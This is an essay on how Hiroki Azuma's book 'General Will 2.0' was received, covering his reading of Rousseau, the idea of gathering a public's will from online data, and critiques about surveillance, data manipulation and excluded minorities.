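# Reception and criticism of Hiroki Azuma's "General Will 2.0" in Japan and abroad

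## What the book proposes and how it reached its readers

In *General Will 2.0*, a work of political philosophy, Hiroki Azuma considers what governments could learn from the records people leave when they search, post and click online. Azuma is a Japanese critic, novelist and philosopher. He recounts in the preface to *Philosophy of the Tourist* that he published his first essay, on Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, in 1993 and later co-founded the Tokyo company Genron. English readers knew him, if at all, for *Otaku: Japan's Database Animals*, a study of obsessive anime and game fans.

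Azuma first published the book as a series of essays, which ran for more than a year in *Hon*, a monthly magazine of the publisher Kodansha. What is now the second chapter appeared there in January 2010. The earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident of March 2011 then struck before the essays came out as a book. Azuma dated his foreword 11 September 2011, exactly six months after the earthquake. According to *Reactions to General will 2.0*, a reader's blog post, he describes there having to choose between printing the essays almost unchanged and rewriting the whole thing. Kodansha published the Japanese book that year, according to the copyright page of the English translation, *General Will 2.0*. Vertical, a New York publisher, issued the translation as a 240-page paperback on 25 November 2014.

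### Rousseau's arithmetic

*General Will 2.0* (Azuma, 2014) starts from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762) and emphasizes the order of events in Rousseau's account. People first form a community, which thereby acquires a general will, and only then set up a government to carry out that will. In Thomas Hobbes's version, people hand their rights to a ruler they already know, so they have no grounds for complaint later. Rousseau's government is a provisional instrument that the people may replace, and a king could serve as well as an assembly. Separating the general will from government lets Azuma look for it outside parliament, parties and ministries.

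Rousseau distinguishes the will of all, which adds up private interests and can go wrong, from the general will, which concerns the common interest and never errs. Azuma finds this too abstract to work with and turns to a passage where Rousseau defines the general will arithmetically, as the "sum of the differences" that remains after removing from the private wills "the pluses and the minuses which cancel each other out".

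Azuma suggests that the will of all adds people's wishes as scalars and the general will adds them as vectors, a distinction from school mathematics that Rousseau did not have. A scalar has only size, so two people who weigh 50 kg each weigh 100 kg together. A vector also has direction, so someone moving south at 50 km/h on a surface moving north at 50 km/h appears to an onlooker to stand still. Azuma's political example is Japanese social spending. One voter wants more for the elderly and another wants more for the young, and a party that promises both without asking what kind of country it is designing lets costs grow rapidly.

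An invented case shows the mechanism. Three residents have views about a hospital. The first number records where each wants it (positive for the east side of town, negative for the west), and the second records how much each wants a hospital at all:

(2, 1) + (−2, 1) + (0, 1) = (0, 3)

The wishes for an eastern and a western site cancel, leaving the shared wish for a hospital. Adding the same wishes as scalars, which ignores the minus sign, gives four units of demand about the site. A council trying to satisfy everyone might then build two hospitals.

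The toy example also shows the method's limits. The council can learn from the total that it should build, but not where. The total doesn't show how sharply people disagreed, since preferences of 200 and −200 would give the same (0, 3). Someone also had to choose the two axes and a scale before adding the preferences. Azuma does not claim to have solved these problems. He calls his reading an amateur's idea and denies that Rousseau had found a formula, but claims that Rousseau thought of the general will as something one could, in principle, compute.

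Azuma's second piece of evidence is Rousseau's rule for the size of a government. In a state of 10,000 citizens, the sovereign people has a force of 10,000 and a single citizen has a force of 1. The ratio of the people's force to the government's should equal the ratio of the government's force to the citizen's, so 10,000/G = G/1, which gives G = 100 governors. Rousseau admitted that headcount was only a stand-in for power. The passage is decent evidence that he liked to reason with ratios, but rather weaker evidence that he thought anyone could calculate what a people wants.

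### A will that forms without conversation

In *How Will the Internet Change the World?*, a lecture to the researchers of a Tokyo consultancy, Azuma (2013) paraphrased Rousseau as saying, roughly, that if citizens have enough information and do not communicate with one another at all, their many private wills always produce the general will. An earlier Japanese translator, Takeo Kuwabara, had softened the condition that citizens not communicate into a warning against forming factions. Azuma called that a mistranslation and took Rousseau's sentence literally, a reading that other scholars dispute.

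Silence would help because people who talk adjust to each other, so their positions converge and fewer independent differences remain to cancel out. Teraoka (2017), in *Towards the New Democratic Accessibility*, writes that in Azuma's reading of Rousseau, the accuracy of the general will depends on the number of differences.

Azuma gave his audience a less abstract example, about welfare benefits. When people have to get along with each other, they agree that a society should look after its members, but on 2channel, an anonymous Japanese message board, they write that claimants gamble the money away at pachinko parlours. The posters have often spent hours searching for information, and they state what they feel without debating, which Azuma thought came remarkably close to Rousseau's definition of the general will. He thought a government should know what the posters wanted, though he did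 not think they were right. He also proposed that "general desire" might translate Rousseau's phrase better than "general will", since the French *volonté* is also the word for wanting a coffee.

Hobbes and John Locke imagined people founding society by rational calculation. In Azuma's account, Rousseau's people would be better off apart but drift together anyway, out of pity and feeling, and a century later Freud developed a theory of such motives. Azuma therefore treats parliamentary speeches and newspaper columns as the conscious part of a nation and the outbursts of the internet as its unconscious. The unconscious part is the pattern that software can find across millions of search queries. Each person knows what they typed, but nobody intends or sees the pattern, which Azuma calls general will 2.0.

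Azuma's model for gathering the general will is Google. Public Seminar's *Otaku Philosophy* (2015) quotes the book's description of the arrangement: "No-one being conscious of Google, but everyone rendering a service to Google." People link to pages for their own reasons, and each link feeds the ranking of search results. In 2013 he also used the example of Amazon's recommendations. A customer who defies a recommendation does not escape the database, because the refusal is recorded there too. He said the general will cannot err in this sense, because it reflects what people want, good or bad. This is a much weaker claim than in his 2010 essay, where he explained Rousseau's general will as infallible because it sets the standard of good.

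The essay in Public Seminar explains that for Azuma, PageRank, Google's method of ranking pages, works like a Freudian dream, in which there is no negation. A link from an outraged critic raises a hateful page's rank just as a link from an admirer does. This is a difficulty for the vector picture, because opposing links don't cancel out. By Azuma's own distinction, their total is a sum of scalars, which is closer to the will of all. Counting links can't fix this, but software that reads what people write and can tell hostility from approval might.

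### Government between the database and debate

Azuma told the 2013 audience that a Japan swayed by its online general will would have to abolish welfare and go to war with its neighbours. The finished book keeps deliberation, meaning the public exchange of reasons, and places government between deliberation and the data, so that the database does not dictate policy. Teraoka quotes the sentence "The contemporary society has two means of knowing itself: state and database."

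In *Rousseau meets Azuma*, Roth and Schäfer reproduce the book's diagram of the arrangement and describe government as a kind of interface between the debates of a society's many publics and the pattern that software draws from people's data traces. The data bring in the wishes of people who never join a debate, while debate stops a surge of feeling from turning straight into law. Azuma calls the combination unconscious democracy.

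In practice, the data act as a constraint on policy. Azuma argued that a correct policy can fail because people do not support it emotionally, just as it can fail for lack of money. For example, friendship with South Korea might be rational for Japan, but a government that pushes it too quickly despite strong mutual dislike will provoke more hate speech. He suggested that officials could release a "beta version" of a policy, watch the reaction, and treat a violent one as a sign that the policy will run into trouble.

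Azuma explained why the database should only warn by contrasting a constitution with open-source software. Volunteers can write software together because running a program shows whether it works. A constitution has no such outside test. Citizens would have to judge their work by standards they were setting as they wrote it, and Azuma thought this circularity could not be resolved. The general will can therefore refuse a policy or bring down a regime, but designing a replacement remains the job of a deliberating elite. This conclusion is less democratic than the book's title might suggest, and in the same session Azuma mused that something like the Chinese Communist Party, a deliberating elite that also pays attention to a rough capitalist society, might be a workable system.

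Azuma's prototype is gentler and draws on Niconico, a Japanese video site where viewers' comments run across the picture as it plays. Politicians discussing a bill in a live broadcast would see from a wave of jeering comments that they had lost the audience. They would go on arguing, but within limits set by the audience's mood. Teraoka connects this with *kuuki*, the "air" of a situation, which Japanese speakers say a tactful person can read.

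Niconico illustrates the constraint well but the unconscious poorly, because viewers type their comments on purpose. They can also read each other's comments, which seems to break the condition that citizens not communicate. Azuma answered this second objection by comparing the site to a concert by Hatsune Miku, a virtual singer, where thousands of people shout at the same figure on the stage without learning anything about one another. He thought that Niconico's users were connected only in this limited way. He may be right, but people who shout together may still be copying one another, and copied opinions do not provide the many small differences that the calculation requires.

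By Roth and Schäfer's account, Azuma began with a more radical plan for a democracy based entirely on the aggregated private behaviour of people online, and saw the need to reconcile it with public deliberation while the serial was running. They present this as an invented conversation between Azuma and Rousseau, so the wording is theirs, but they cite pages in the Japanese book, and its structure supports their account. The essay of January 2010 ends by placing the general will outside everything people usually think of as politics, and the diagram with government in the middle appears on page 139.

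Because the book collects the serial essays, it contains both positions, and much of the later criticism depends on which one a reader takes to be Azuma's. The position that includes deliberation is the stronger candidate, since he ended the book with it and was still defending it in 2013, some years before he revised the theory again.

### The first readers

The book's publicity, by contrast, emphasized doubts about deliberation. *東浩紀の新しい書籍『一般意志2.0 ルソー、フロイト、グーグル』*, a Japanese launch notice on an architecture site, asks whether talking a problem through is really the democratic way to handle it, and suggests that democracy as people know it may be outdated. It does not say that deliberation would survive. The notice also reports a strong response to the serial, but such claims are to be expected in publicity.

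The questions after the 2013 lecture are better evidence of how an informed Japanese audience received the idea. One consultant, Soichiro Komatsu, compared the general will to Adam Smith's invisible hand. Azuma agreed that they were alike and said he had heard the comparison several times since publication. But he said that a market registers what people will buy and cannot register what they hate, whereas language can. Iwao Nakatani, who headed the consultancy, asked whether democratic decisions were supposed to obey the general will. Azuma said they were not, and confirmed that it was merely one piece of information for working out the common good.

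Yusuke Miyamoto, a market researcher, asked why voters would elect politicians who stand for reason against the desires of people online when a rival can promise to satisfy those desires. Azuma hoped the four or six years between elections would counter online moods that change by the minute. He also suggested banning politicians from television and newspapers, but admitted that this was unlikely to happen. Miyamoto then asked how anyone would judge the candidates without that information. Azuma said the question was hard to answer, and that he had never thought mass elections picked out the best people anyway. Miyamoto's objection still stands, because Azuma's model depends on a government able to resist the database, and he did not explain where such a government would come from.

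The publisher's synopsis of *General Will 2.0* addresses citizens who find caring about politics "increasingly difficult and false". The book received few reviews in English, and the most substantial, a 2015 essay in Public Seminar, is mostly about *Otaku*. The reviewer found Azuma's approach at least novel compared with the usual complaints about surveillance, grouped the book with utopian and dystopian fiction, and objected that Azuma passes too quickly over who owns the database.

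Among academic readers, Teraoka defended the proposal as a way to take account of people whom debate leaves out because they have no interest in politics, and insisted that it supplements deliberation. Roth and Schäfer were intrigued but unpersuaded, and voiced their response through a fictional Rousseau who reads the book on a tablet in a Geneva park. *Reactions to General will 2.0*, one blogger's response, called the book "tremendously provocative" but too immature to be influential. The blogger also suspected problems with the translation and thought that Azuma had misunderstood PageRank.

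## Whether online traces can express a general will or replace debate

### What Rousseau meant by "communication"

Azuma's calculation rests on one clause of *The Social Contract*, in which the citizens have "aucune communication entre eux" (no communication among themselves). Roth and Schäfer think he misread it. They argue this through a fictional Rousseau, an old man in a park, and an invented "Azuma", whose concessions should not be attributed to the real Azuma.

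The old man argues partly from the meaning of *communication*, which he says in Rousseau's day meant having a connection with somebody. A German edition translates it as *Verbindung* ("connection"), but this is rather weak evidence, since it shows how the translator understood Rousseau, not how Rousseau's contemporaries spoke.

The context is better evidence. Rousseau's next sentence begins "But when factions arise", and he explains that people who join a faction take on its will, leaving only as many voters as there are associations. Suppose 900 townspeople belong to three disciplined parties. A vote then registers only three opinions, and if one party grows to 500 members, only its opinion counts. Roth and Schäfer compare this with lobbying and party politics today. They also quote the political philosopher Joshua Cohen, who in *Rousseau: A Free Community of Equals* (2010) reads Rousseau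 as hostile "not to communication but to factionalization". A faction presses its members to repeat its opinion instead of giving their own, so the vote arguably carries less information. On this reading, citizens may debate freely, provided each then votes on their own judgement.

Cohen's reading fits the whole passage better, though the clause does say "no communication", and a people that never talked would have no factions. Azuma could drop the requirement that citizens not communicate and keep much of his theory, because Cohen's point about lost information is close to his own point about small differences. But he would then have a new problem, since he describes the web as a "village-like" space of subcultural communities, and these look more like Rousseau's factions than like the independent citizens Rousseau wanted. Rousseau did add that a state with partial associations should have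 many of them, of equal strength, but online subcultures, though numerous, are hardly equal.

Roth and Schäfer also dispute what a general will is. Their old man describes it as the minimum that people must agree on for their society to last, a will to live together and shape a common future. People hold it knowingly and despite their differences. Rousseau wrote that opposed interests made societies necessary and shared interests made them possible. Someone who clicks "like" on Facebook makes no such commitment to living together. The old man also worries that a sum or an average would obscure the differences that Rousseau wanted a community to leave intact.

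Azuma has a partial answer, since he also puts the founding of the community first. He could say that people make the commitment at the founding and that the traces show what they want afterwards. But then the database contains evidence of what an existing community wants. It can't create the bond that makes those people a community, and it doesn't have the authority Rousseau gave to the general will.

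### Pity, and the trouble with adding wishes

Akira Kato begins the research note *ルソーの「一般意志」とは何か* ("What Is Rousseau's General Will?", 2019) with Azuma's book and calls its interpretation a complete misreading. According to Kato, Azuma mistook the general will for collective intelligence, the ability of groups to find answers that no member would have found alone. Kato objects that Rousseau called a collection of individual wills "the will of all", not the general will.

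Kato's own footnote weakens the charge. It quotes Azuma as writing that the general will exists mathematically and is not the sum of individual wills, so he plainly knew the distinction. The objection applies better to his model, PageRank, which only adds links together.

Kato adds that events had refuted Azuma by 2019, because the Arab uprisings had stalled, China had tightened its control of social media, and online debate elsewhere had sunk into populism. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it counts against the hope that people would deliberate well on social media, whereas Azuma expected anger and prejudice there and wanted governments to know about them. Events since 2011 count more strongly against his assumption that politicians could watch such feelings without giving in to them.

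Kato's alternative starts from pity, the natural dislike of seeing others suffer that Rousseau described in his *Discourse on Inequality*. Rousseau drew from it the maxim that people should seek their own good with the least possible harm to others. Kato calls this attitude negative altruism because it requires people to limit the harm they do, but not to put others first. Each person's will then has a part aimed at private advantage and a part aimed at sparing others. Removing the private part from everyone's will leaves the common interest.

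Kato uses a footnote in *The Social Contract* to show how people with different interests could come to agree. In the footnote, Rousseau cites the marquis d'Argenson's remark that two interests agree by opposition to a third. A and B find what they share against C, then A and C do the same against B, and B and C against A. Kato extends the procedure from three people to a whole society, with negative altruism making each agreement possible.

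Azuma also starts from pity, but he takes it as a reason to look for a society's feelings online, while Kato draws from it a standard that wishes have to meet. Azuma gives the example of message-board users who resent welfare claimants. His database includes their resentment, but on Kato's reading it could hardly be part of the general will, since it shows no wish to spare anybody harm.

However, Kato does not recommend Rousseau's version. He points out that some people enjoy the suffering of others, and that a state depending on universal altruism will end up enforcing it. He cites Rousseau's statement that a citizen must die when the ruler says his death would serve the state. Azuma's weaker general will is less faithful to Rousseau, but it avoids this danger because it limits governments and commands nobody. Kato ends by suggesting that information science might be used to reinterpret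 the social contract, but he thinks Rousseau's general will forms through communication, which Azuma's reading excludes.

Kato also reports a criticism by Toru Nishigaki, who wrote a book on collective intelligence in 2013. Without naming Azuma, Nishigaki asked whether the "utopians" of online collective intelligence had heard of Arrow's theorem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one can satisfy all of a few modest conditions. The rule must accept any set of rankings and always produce a consistent order. It must also respect unanimous preferences, compare two options only by how people rank those two, and give no single person the power to dictate the result.

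Three voters are enough to show the difficulty:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Among three voters, two can prefer A to B, two can prefer B to C, and two can prefer C to A. Majority voting then gives the group no consistent ranking, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent.

The theorem does not strictly apply to Azuma's vectors, because they record how strongly people want things as well as the order in which they want them. But the software must then put everyone's strength of feeling on a common scale, and online traces give it little basis for doing so. For example, one person might post ten furious messages about a new road, while another, who will lose her house to it, searches once for a solicitor. The vector arithmetic does not determine how much each of them should count.

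### Messages between friends

Roth and Schäfer doubt that online traces contain any political wishes to add up. They connect Azuma's picture of the internet with the sociologist Akihiro Kitada's idea of "connective sociality", in which people send messages mainly to stay in touch, so what a message says matters less than the fact that somebody sent it. The old man remarks that on this account every tweet becomes an "@", the sign used to address another user.

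This description is a problem for Azuma, because if friends write mainly to keep each other company, the content of their messages is poor evidence of what they want from a government. Roth and Schäfer also suspect that people write so emotionally partly because they know they are not taking part in politics. Someone who grumbles to friends that all politicians should be locked up would probably say something else at a public hearing. Software would record the remark but not the understanding between friends that made it harmless.

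They also object on moral grounds, asking whether anyone has the right to "patronize" people who chat with their friends by evaluating the chat as a political statement without consulting them. Azuma might reply by distinguishing a statement from a symptom. If searches for care-home fees double in a year, officials can infer that the cost of care worries people without treating the searches as views on taxation. Used this way, traces resemble hospital admissions or traffic counts, which governments consult without patronizing anyone.

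The distinction helps only if the data merely inform officials, but Azuma also gives the general will the power to reject a policy. Rejecting a policy is a political act, and attributing it to people who were only talking to friends means speaking for them. Asking their permission would not repair the theory either, because people who know that a government is reading will start writing with the government in mind, and their messages will become the deliberate opinions that Azuma wanted to look past.

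Roth and Schäfer do not entirely reject the unconscious side of politics. They point Azuma to the geographer Nigel Thrift, who treats feelings people do not put into words as a "modest supplement" to conventional politics, a much smaller role than a power of refusal.

### The charge of technocracy

In *Infocracy* (German 2021, English 2022), Byung-Chul Han, a Korean-born philosopher based in Germany, objects that if software can discover what people want, politicians may seem to have little left to do. He calls the belief that data processing can replace public argument "dataism". His chapter on "digital rationality" opens with a long quotation from pages 68 and 69 of the English *General Will 2.0*, which he presents as the dataists' view.

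In the quoted passage, Azuma writes that society has become too complex and information too plentiful for individuals to process. Hannah Arendt and Jürgen Habermas, the philosophers most associated with the ideal of public debate, assumed that citizens share enough common ground to begin a discussion. Azuma thinks that citizens can no longer believe they share this ground, and that the public sphere they described does not exist.

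Habermas calls a person rational who gives reasons, hears criticism and learns from mistakes. According to Han, dataists see this as a slow way of handling information and expect machines that find patterns in large amounts of data to do better. On this view, he writes, parties lose their purpose, and experts and computer scientists replace politicians. In a passage that Sánchez Lorda (2026) quotes at length in *Between Critique and Determinism*, Han says that some political discourse survives but is "of secondary importance".

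Han also calls Rousseau the first dataist. Like Azuma, he takes "aucune communication" literally and reads the general will as a computable quantity that discussion would only distort, but he does not share Azuma's enthusiasm for the idea. Roth and Schäfer reject this reading of Rousseau in both writers. They had already noticed it in a 2013 essay by Han, and they suggest that he probably took it from Azuma. This is a guess, and Azuma's book had not yet been translated into English at the time.

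Han's use of the quotation is unfair to Azuma's book. In the passage, Azuma diagnoses what has gone wrong with debate, and he goes on to propose a remedy that includes debate. Six pages later, in a sentence that Teraoka quotes, he suggests that if politics does require conscious communication, a politics without communication may be needed "precisely for its realization". In the Japanese edition, he writes that "logical deliberation prevents a dominance of the database" (Roth and Schäfer's translation). Nothing in Han's chapter suggests that Azuma wrote either sentence.

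Han attributes the vision of government by computer scientists to dataists in general, often with the phrase "they would argue", and does not say that Azuma himself wants this. He singles out Alex Pentland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as a committed dataist. The distinction is easily lost, as in Tononi (2024), *Democracy and Information in the Age of Digitalization*, a review of Han's book that cites Azuma beside the behaviourist B. F. Skinner for the view that communication has become obsolete.

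Han's criticism still partly holds. According to Roth and Schäfer, the members of Azuma's new government replace parties and act as ministers, not representatives, so party democracy is at stake, as Han says. Azuma also leaves policy design to an elite. Because the members of this elite debate with each other, his proposal is less technocratic than the one Han describes, but ordinary citizens influence policy mainly through data they did not mean to supply.

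Han's contrast between arguments and algorithms is also a fair challenge to the database half of the scheme. If a minister gives a bad reason for a treaty, an opponent can show what is wrong with it, and the minister can improve or withdraw it. Analysts can check whether the database measured hostility to the treaty correctly, but the measurement contains no reason that anyone could answer. Ministers who want to know why people object will have to ask them, and so return to debate.

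It is harder to say how much of democracy would be lost, because Han never specifies which kind of democracy he is defending. Sánchez Lorda makes this criticism and also faults Han for determinism and a lack of empirical evidence. The kind matters because Azuma's arrangement conflicts with a deliberative ideal, in which decisions get their authority from the reasons people exchange, but might be acceptable to someone who mainly wants a check on rulers.

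Han had earlier been much closer to Azuma. De Simone (2016), reviewing the Italian edition of Han's 2013 essay, describes an attempt to find a politics for the internet without nostalgia for Habermas. In the essay, Han proposed that big data give access to wishes people are not aware of, and that governments could connect the distribution of those wishes with their decisions. He imagined that Rousseau, who liked solitude, would today be a *hikikomori*, a recluse who lives through a computer. Suetzl (2017), in *Beyond the Digital Swarm?*, reports that Han asked whether a rationality that precedes discussion might even bring more justice and democracy than Habermas's kind.

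Han posed this as a question, and the afterword to the Italian edition calls the essay a provocative pamphlet, so it may not have been a settled conviction. Still, in 2013 Han was exploring a democracy without communication, while Azuma had already made room for deliberation in 2011. The dataist position Han attacks in *Infocracy* is at least as close to his own earlier essay as to Azuma's finished book.

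### People whom debate leaves out

The best argument in Azuma's favour, which appears in Han's early essay, is that data can include anyone who leaves a trace, even a recluse. Teraoka bases a full defence of Azuma on it.

Teraoka argues that deliberation assumes participants who know the subject, can reason about it in public and want to do so. Feminist critics have long objected that the ideal shut out women and minorities, and others have responded by proposing additional publics or online forums. Teraoka thinks these remedies still favour people who want to speak and offer nothing to those with no interest in politics. He says a democracy cannot ignore such people, because they still have wishes and because society may have produced their lack of interest. He traces the habit of ignoring them to ancient Greece, where free men could deliberate because slaves did the work.

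To explain how people can contribute without trying to, Teraoka turns to Azuma's earlier work on Jacques Derrida and to Freud's comparison of the mind with a child's writing pad. When the child lifts the pad's waxed paper, the writing disappears from view, but the grooves remain in the wax slab beneath. Similarly, people forget what they searched for or posted, but it remains in the database. Teraoka calls the resulting politics "mis-communication" because a message can reach and influence strangers its sender never had in mind.

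Teraoka uses this idea to answer the American political theorist Jodi Dean, who argues that online petitions and posts relieve people of guilt about their political inactivity, while the messages circulate without reaching anyone with power. He replies that Dean considers only messages that people send on purpose. In Azuma's system, a message may have an effect even if its author had no political aim. Teraoka admits that most traces will probably end up as noise and that nobody can rely on such accidents to bring about social change.

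The defence shows that deliberation has a gap, and that Azuma meant to supplement debate. But it equates affecting a decision with having a voice in it. Having a voice means being able to explain what one meant, object to a misunderstanding and change one's mind. A recluse whose online traces are collected in a database can do none of this, and may never learn that he contributed. Roth and Schäfer's charge of patronising people applies most strongly to the group that Teraoka wants to include, since its members are the least likely to correct misunderstandings. There is also a case for trying to interest people in politics before resorting to their search history, given Rousseau's warning, which Roth and Schäfer quote, that a state is lost once its citizens say of its affairs, "What do I care?"

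Teraoka leaves procedural legitimacy, surveillance and manipulation for another occasion. Yet legitimacy is central to his argument, because someone has to decide what happens when data and debate conflict. Suppose a parliament votes to raise welfare benefits after months of discussion, but posts and searches show intense hostility. If ministers may overrule the hostility, the people whom debate leaves out have only as much influence as ministers choose to give them. If the hostility blocks the law, people who gave no reasons defeat people who did, and whoever set the level at which hostility counts as a refusal has in effect decided the matter. A referendum would settle it openly, but politically inactive people are the most likely not to vote.

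Azuma seems to want the ministers to decide, since he called the general will only one piece of information. He also said that it could refuse a policy, but gave no rule for telling a refusal from a warning. Teraoka appeals to Freud, who thought that people cannot escape their unconscious but can guide it by reason. The comparison works for one person, who has both the impulses and the reason that restrains them. In a state, the impulses and the restraint may come from different people, and those whose wishes the government overrules can fairly ask what entitles the others to restrain them.

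## Surveillance, manipulation of data and the fate of minorities

### Collecting the traces

In Azuma's scheme, companies collect most of the data that ministers weigh against debate. Google keeps the searches, Amazon the purchases, and Twitter and Facebook the posts. The pattern Azuma is looking for appears only in very large numbers of records, so someone has to keep them for a long time. He calls a society that does this a *sō-kiroku shakai*, which Roth and Schäfer translate as "ubiquitous recording society".

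Their invented Azuma touches on consent in passing, when he describes personal data and opinions as "voluntarily published", but the publisher of Azuma's book writes that people leave traces "without always meaning to". "Voluntarily published" describes restaurant reviews and message-board posts fairly well. It hardly fits search queries, such as one about the symptoms of a disease, which the user reveals only to a company. Yet these queries come closest to what Azuma means by an unconscious.

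Teraoka, who defends the book, values "the accidental contribution of unwilling participants' unconscious desires". By "unwilling" he presumably means people who stay out of politics, not people who object to the use of their data, but the two groups can't be distinguished in a database. A right to opt out would let the objectors leave, but it might also remove some of the politically withdrawn people whose inclusion was the best argument for the scheme.

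A defender of Azuma's proposal could reply that a government needs only totals, not names. This would limit what officials see, but the totals still come from individual records, which the companies holding them may pass on. Tabata's survey of writing on surveillance, *21世紀の監視社会論* ("Theories of the Surveillance Society in the 21st Century", 2026), cites Chris Jay Hoofnagle's 2003 article "Big Brother's Little Helpers", on American data brokers that supplied personal information to the government.

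*Reactions to General will 2.0* doubts that companies such as Google and Apple deserve Azuma's trust. Google says it wants to organize the world's information, but the blogger suspects that advertisers' profits come first. The blogger had owned Apple shares and found the company uninterested in shareholders' ideas, and so considers Azuma's suggestion that shareholders influence the two companies naive. One shareholder's experience proves little, but it is fair to ask who could hold such companies to account.

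According to Tabata, Japanese critics of surveillance mostly target the state, while Western critics often target companies too. The Japanese government met strong resistance when it linked the country's resident registers in 2002 so that public offices could share four basic facts about each person. Opponents sued the state in 35 places, and only about 5% of the population took the accompanying identity card, though this may reflect indifference as much as fear. Still, Azuma's database would hold far more than four facts, and it would combine the state's power with the companies' records.

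Azuma had contributed to this debate himself. In a series of magazine essays in 2002 and 2003, he drew on the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze to describe what he called "environmental management" power, which arranges people's surroundings so that they act as the designer wants, without trying to change how they think. He contrasted it with the power of a prison where inmates learn to watch themselves because they might be watched at any moment.

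The legal philosopher Takehiro Ohya's essay *Society 5.0 と人格なき統治* ("Society 5.0 and Government without Persons", 2021) discusses the Japanese government's plan to link sensors, AI and robots. Ohya, who has high blood pressure, imagines a vending machine that reads his medical records and stops offering him salty soup. His main argument is that such systems treat people as objects to observe and their deliberate acts as interference. An air conditioner that senses skin temperature, for example, works best if nobody tries to influence it. The essay does not mention Azuma, but the argument applies to him because he also prefers what people reveal without meaning to.

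Ohya fears that such a society would have no room for lies or disobedience, even good ones. In his example, a poor mother orders one bowl of noodles for her child and says she isn't hungry, but a smart speaker announces that she is. He also describes Chinese street displays that shame jaywalkers, and asks what they would do to someone who runs back into the road to help an old man who has fallen.

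This second worry is less of a problem for Azuma. People can type false things into a search box, though they can't suppress involuntary reactions such as goosebumps, and his ministers would decide what to do, so no policy would take effect automatically. But even if ministers overruled the database, they would still have watched everyone. The book's usual defence, that the data only constrain policy, doesn't answer an objection to collecting them.

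### Who draws the picture

Roth and Schäfer's strongest criticism of Azuma concerns how the records are then processed. They borrow the media theorist Lev Manovich's idea of a "politics of mapping", in which particular people decide which data to convert, how to convert it, and how to present the result. Someone has to decide how the software separates jokes from threats and whether last year's posts still count. Those choices come before a minister sees anything, so the picture of what people want is political from the start.

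Google has had its own reasons to stress that people shape its rankings. Roth and Schäfer mention a legal opinion that the company commissioned from the American jurist Eugene Volokh, who concluded that the right to free speech protects algorithms because people make them. If courts accept this, a government that relies on a search engine to learn the general will may have little power to dictate how the engine ranks results.

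Users can manipulate the result without the company's involvement. Suppose 1,000 people post about a bill, 550 in favour and 450 against. Counting each post as +1 or −1 gives a score of +100. If 40 of the opponents then open five extra accounts each and post one complaint from each new account, there are 650 posts against the bill and the score falls to −100, although nobody has changed their mind.

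Counting people instead of accounts would stop anyone from using extra accounts to skew the data, but only if the operator can link every account to a person. Azuma valued anonymous boards because people say things there that they wouldn't say under their own names. Linking accounts to people would therefore increase surveillance and make posts less frank.

Changing how comments are ranked can distort the result even without fake accounts. To make discussion readable on Niconico, the video site that Azuma used as his prototype, the blogger suggested showing only a few comments at a time and letting viewers vote them up or down. If the same 1,000 people vote for their own side's comments and against the other's, every comment in favour of the bill scores 550 − 450 = +100 and every comment against it scores −100. A politician who reads the top ten comments will see ten in favour. If the newest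 comments came first, five or six of the ten would be in favour, assuming people on both sides comment equally often.

Rankings also influence what people want. In a review of Toru Nishigaki's study of AI, *AI Genron* (2018), Katsuya Yamamoto recalls the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's "dependence effect", in which advertising creates wants. Yamamoto thinks that recommendations based on browsing history probably do the same, which makes it hard to say how far people still choose for themselves. The review doesn't mention Azuma, but the point raises a problem for him, because a company could promote a topic for a month, record the clicks, and give them to the government as evidence of what the public cares about.

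According to Yamamoto, Nishigaki fears that someone will secretly steer an AI system and persuade the public to accept its output as an oracle. He also expects human and machine judgements to become so entangled that nobody can say who is responsible for a decision. Azuma guards against this by leaving decisions to ministers. But a minister who wants to drop an awkward policy could still claim that the nation's unconscious had rejected it, and the claim would be hard to disprove.

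Roth and Schäfer warn that marketing departments, secret services, public relations campaigns and populists could use the project as a tool, and complain that Azuma deals with this "only superficially". Azuma later largely conceded the point about populists. In an interview with The Japan Times (2015), he said that the governing Liberal Democratic Party was using the internet "to foster populism" rather than to make decisions in a new way, and that things had got worse since the book came out.

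Deliberation offers some protection against manipulated data. A parliament suspicious of a sudden wave of hostility can commission a survey or question the analysts, provided the law lets it inspect their methods. But this works only when outsiders manipulate the data. Azuma trusts politicians to correct a distorted picture, and those who gain from the distortion have no reason to do so.

### The people missing from the data

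Even honest data and faultless software can give the wrong answer. Suppose a town of 1,000 people is thinking of cutting a bus line, and 900 of them leave traces online:

| Residents | Cut the line | Keep the line |
|---|---|---|
| 900 who leave traces | 480 | 420 |
| 100 who are offline | 0 | 100 |
| Whole town | 480 | 520 |

In the data, 53% favour cutting the line, but 52% of the whole town wants to keep it. The majority flips like this only if more than 80 of the 100 offline residents want the bus. Such a lopsided split is plausible, since people without internet access are often old or poor and may have no other way to get to the doctor.

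Roth and Schäfer raise this objection directly against the book, pointing out that money and education affect who can use the internet, so a system that includes people who communicate online may exclude everyone else. They add that much of the social web is hierarchical or closed. The software may miss a resident who discusses the bus only in a private group, just as it misses one who has no computer.

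Collecting more traces from the same 900 people won't help. The council could give extra weight to the pensioners who are online, as pollsters do with groups they have undersampled, but this assumes they want the same things as pensioners who are offline. The two groups may well disagree about a bus line, because someone who can order groceries online needs the bus less.

The book's defence works best in this case. A councillor who knows that 100 residents are missing from the data can visit them or hold a hearing, and the council can then set the 53% aside if the data are only one piece of information. However, the council cannot tell from the total that anyone is missing, so it has to find out some other way. Teraoka praises the database for reaching people whom debate leaves out, but it misses people who leave no traces online, and those who also never attend a hearing are left out of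 both halves of Azuma's system.

### Ninety against ten

Putting every resident online would solve the problem of the bus line, but not the problem of minorities. Suppose all 100 inhabitants of a village leave traces, and 90 of them want to close a language class that the other ten attend. If each wish to close the class counts as +1 and each wish to keep it as −1, the total is +80. The total would also be +80 if 80 people favoured closing the class and 20 didn't care, so an official who sees only the total can't tell whether closing the class would hurt anyone.

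The village supports Roth and Schäfer's concern that an average hides people's differences. In their translation, Azuma describes the general will as a "leveled wish of all". They quote a footnote in which Rousseau says that without different interests people would hardly notice the common interest, and politics "would cease to be an art".

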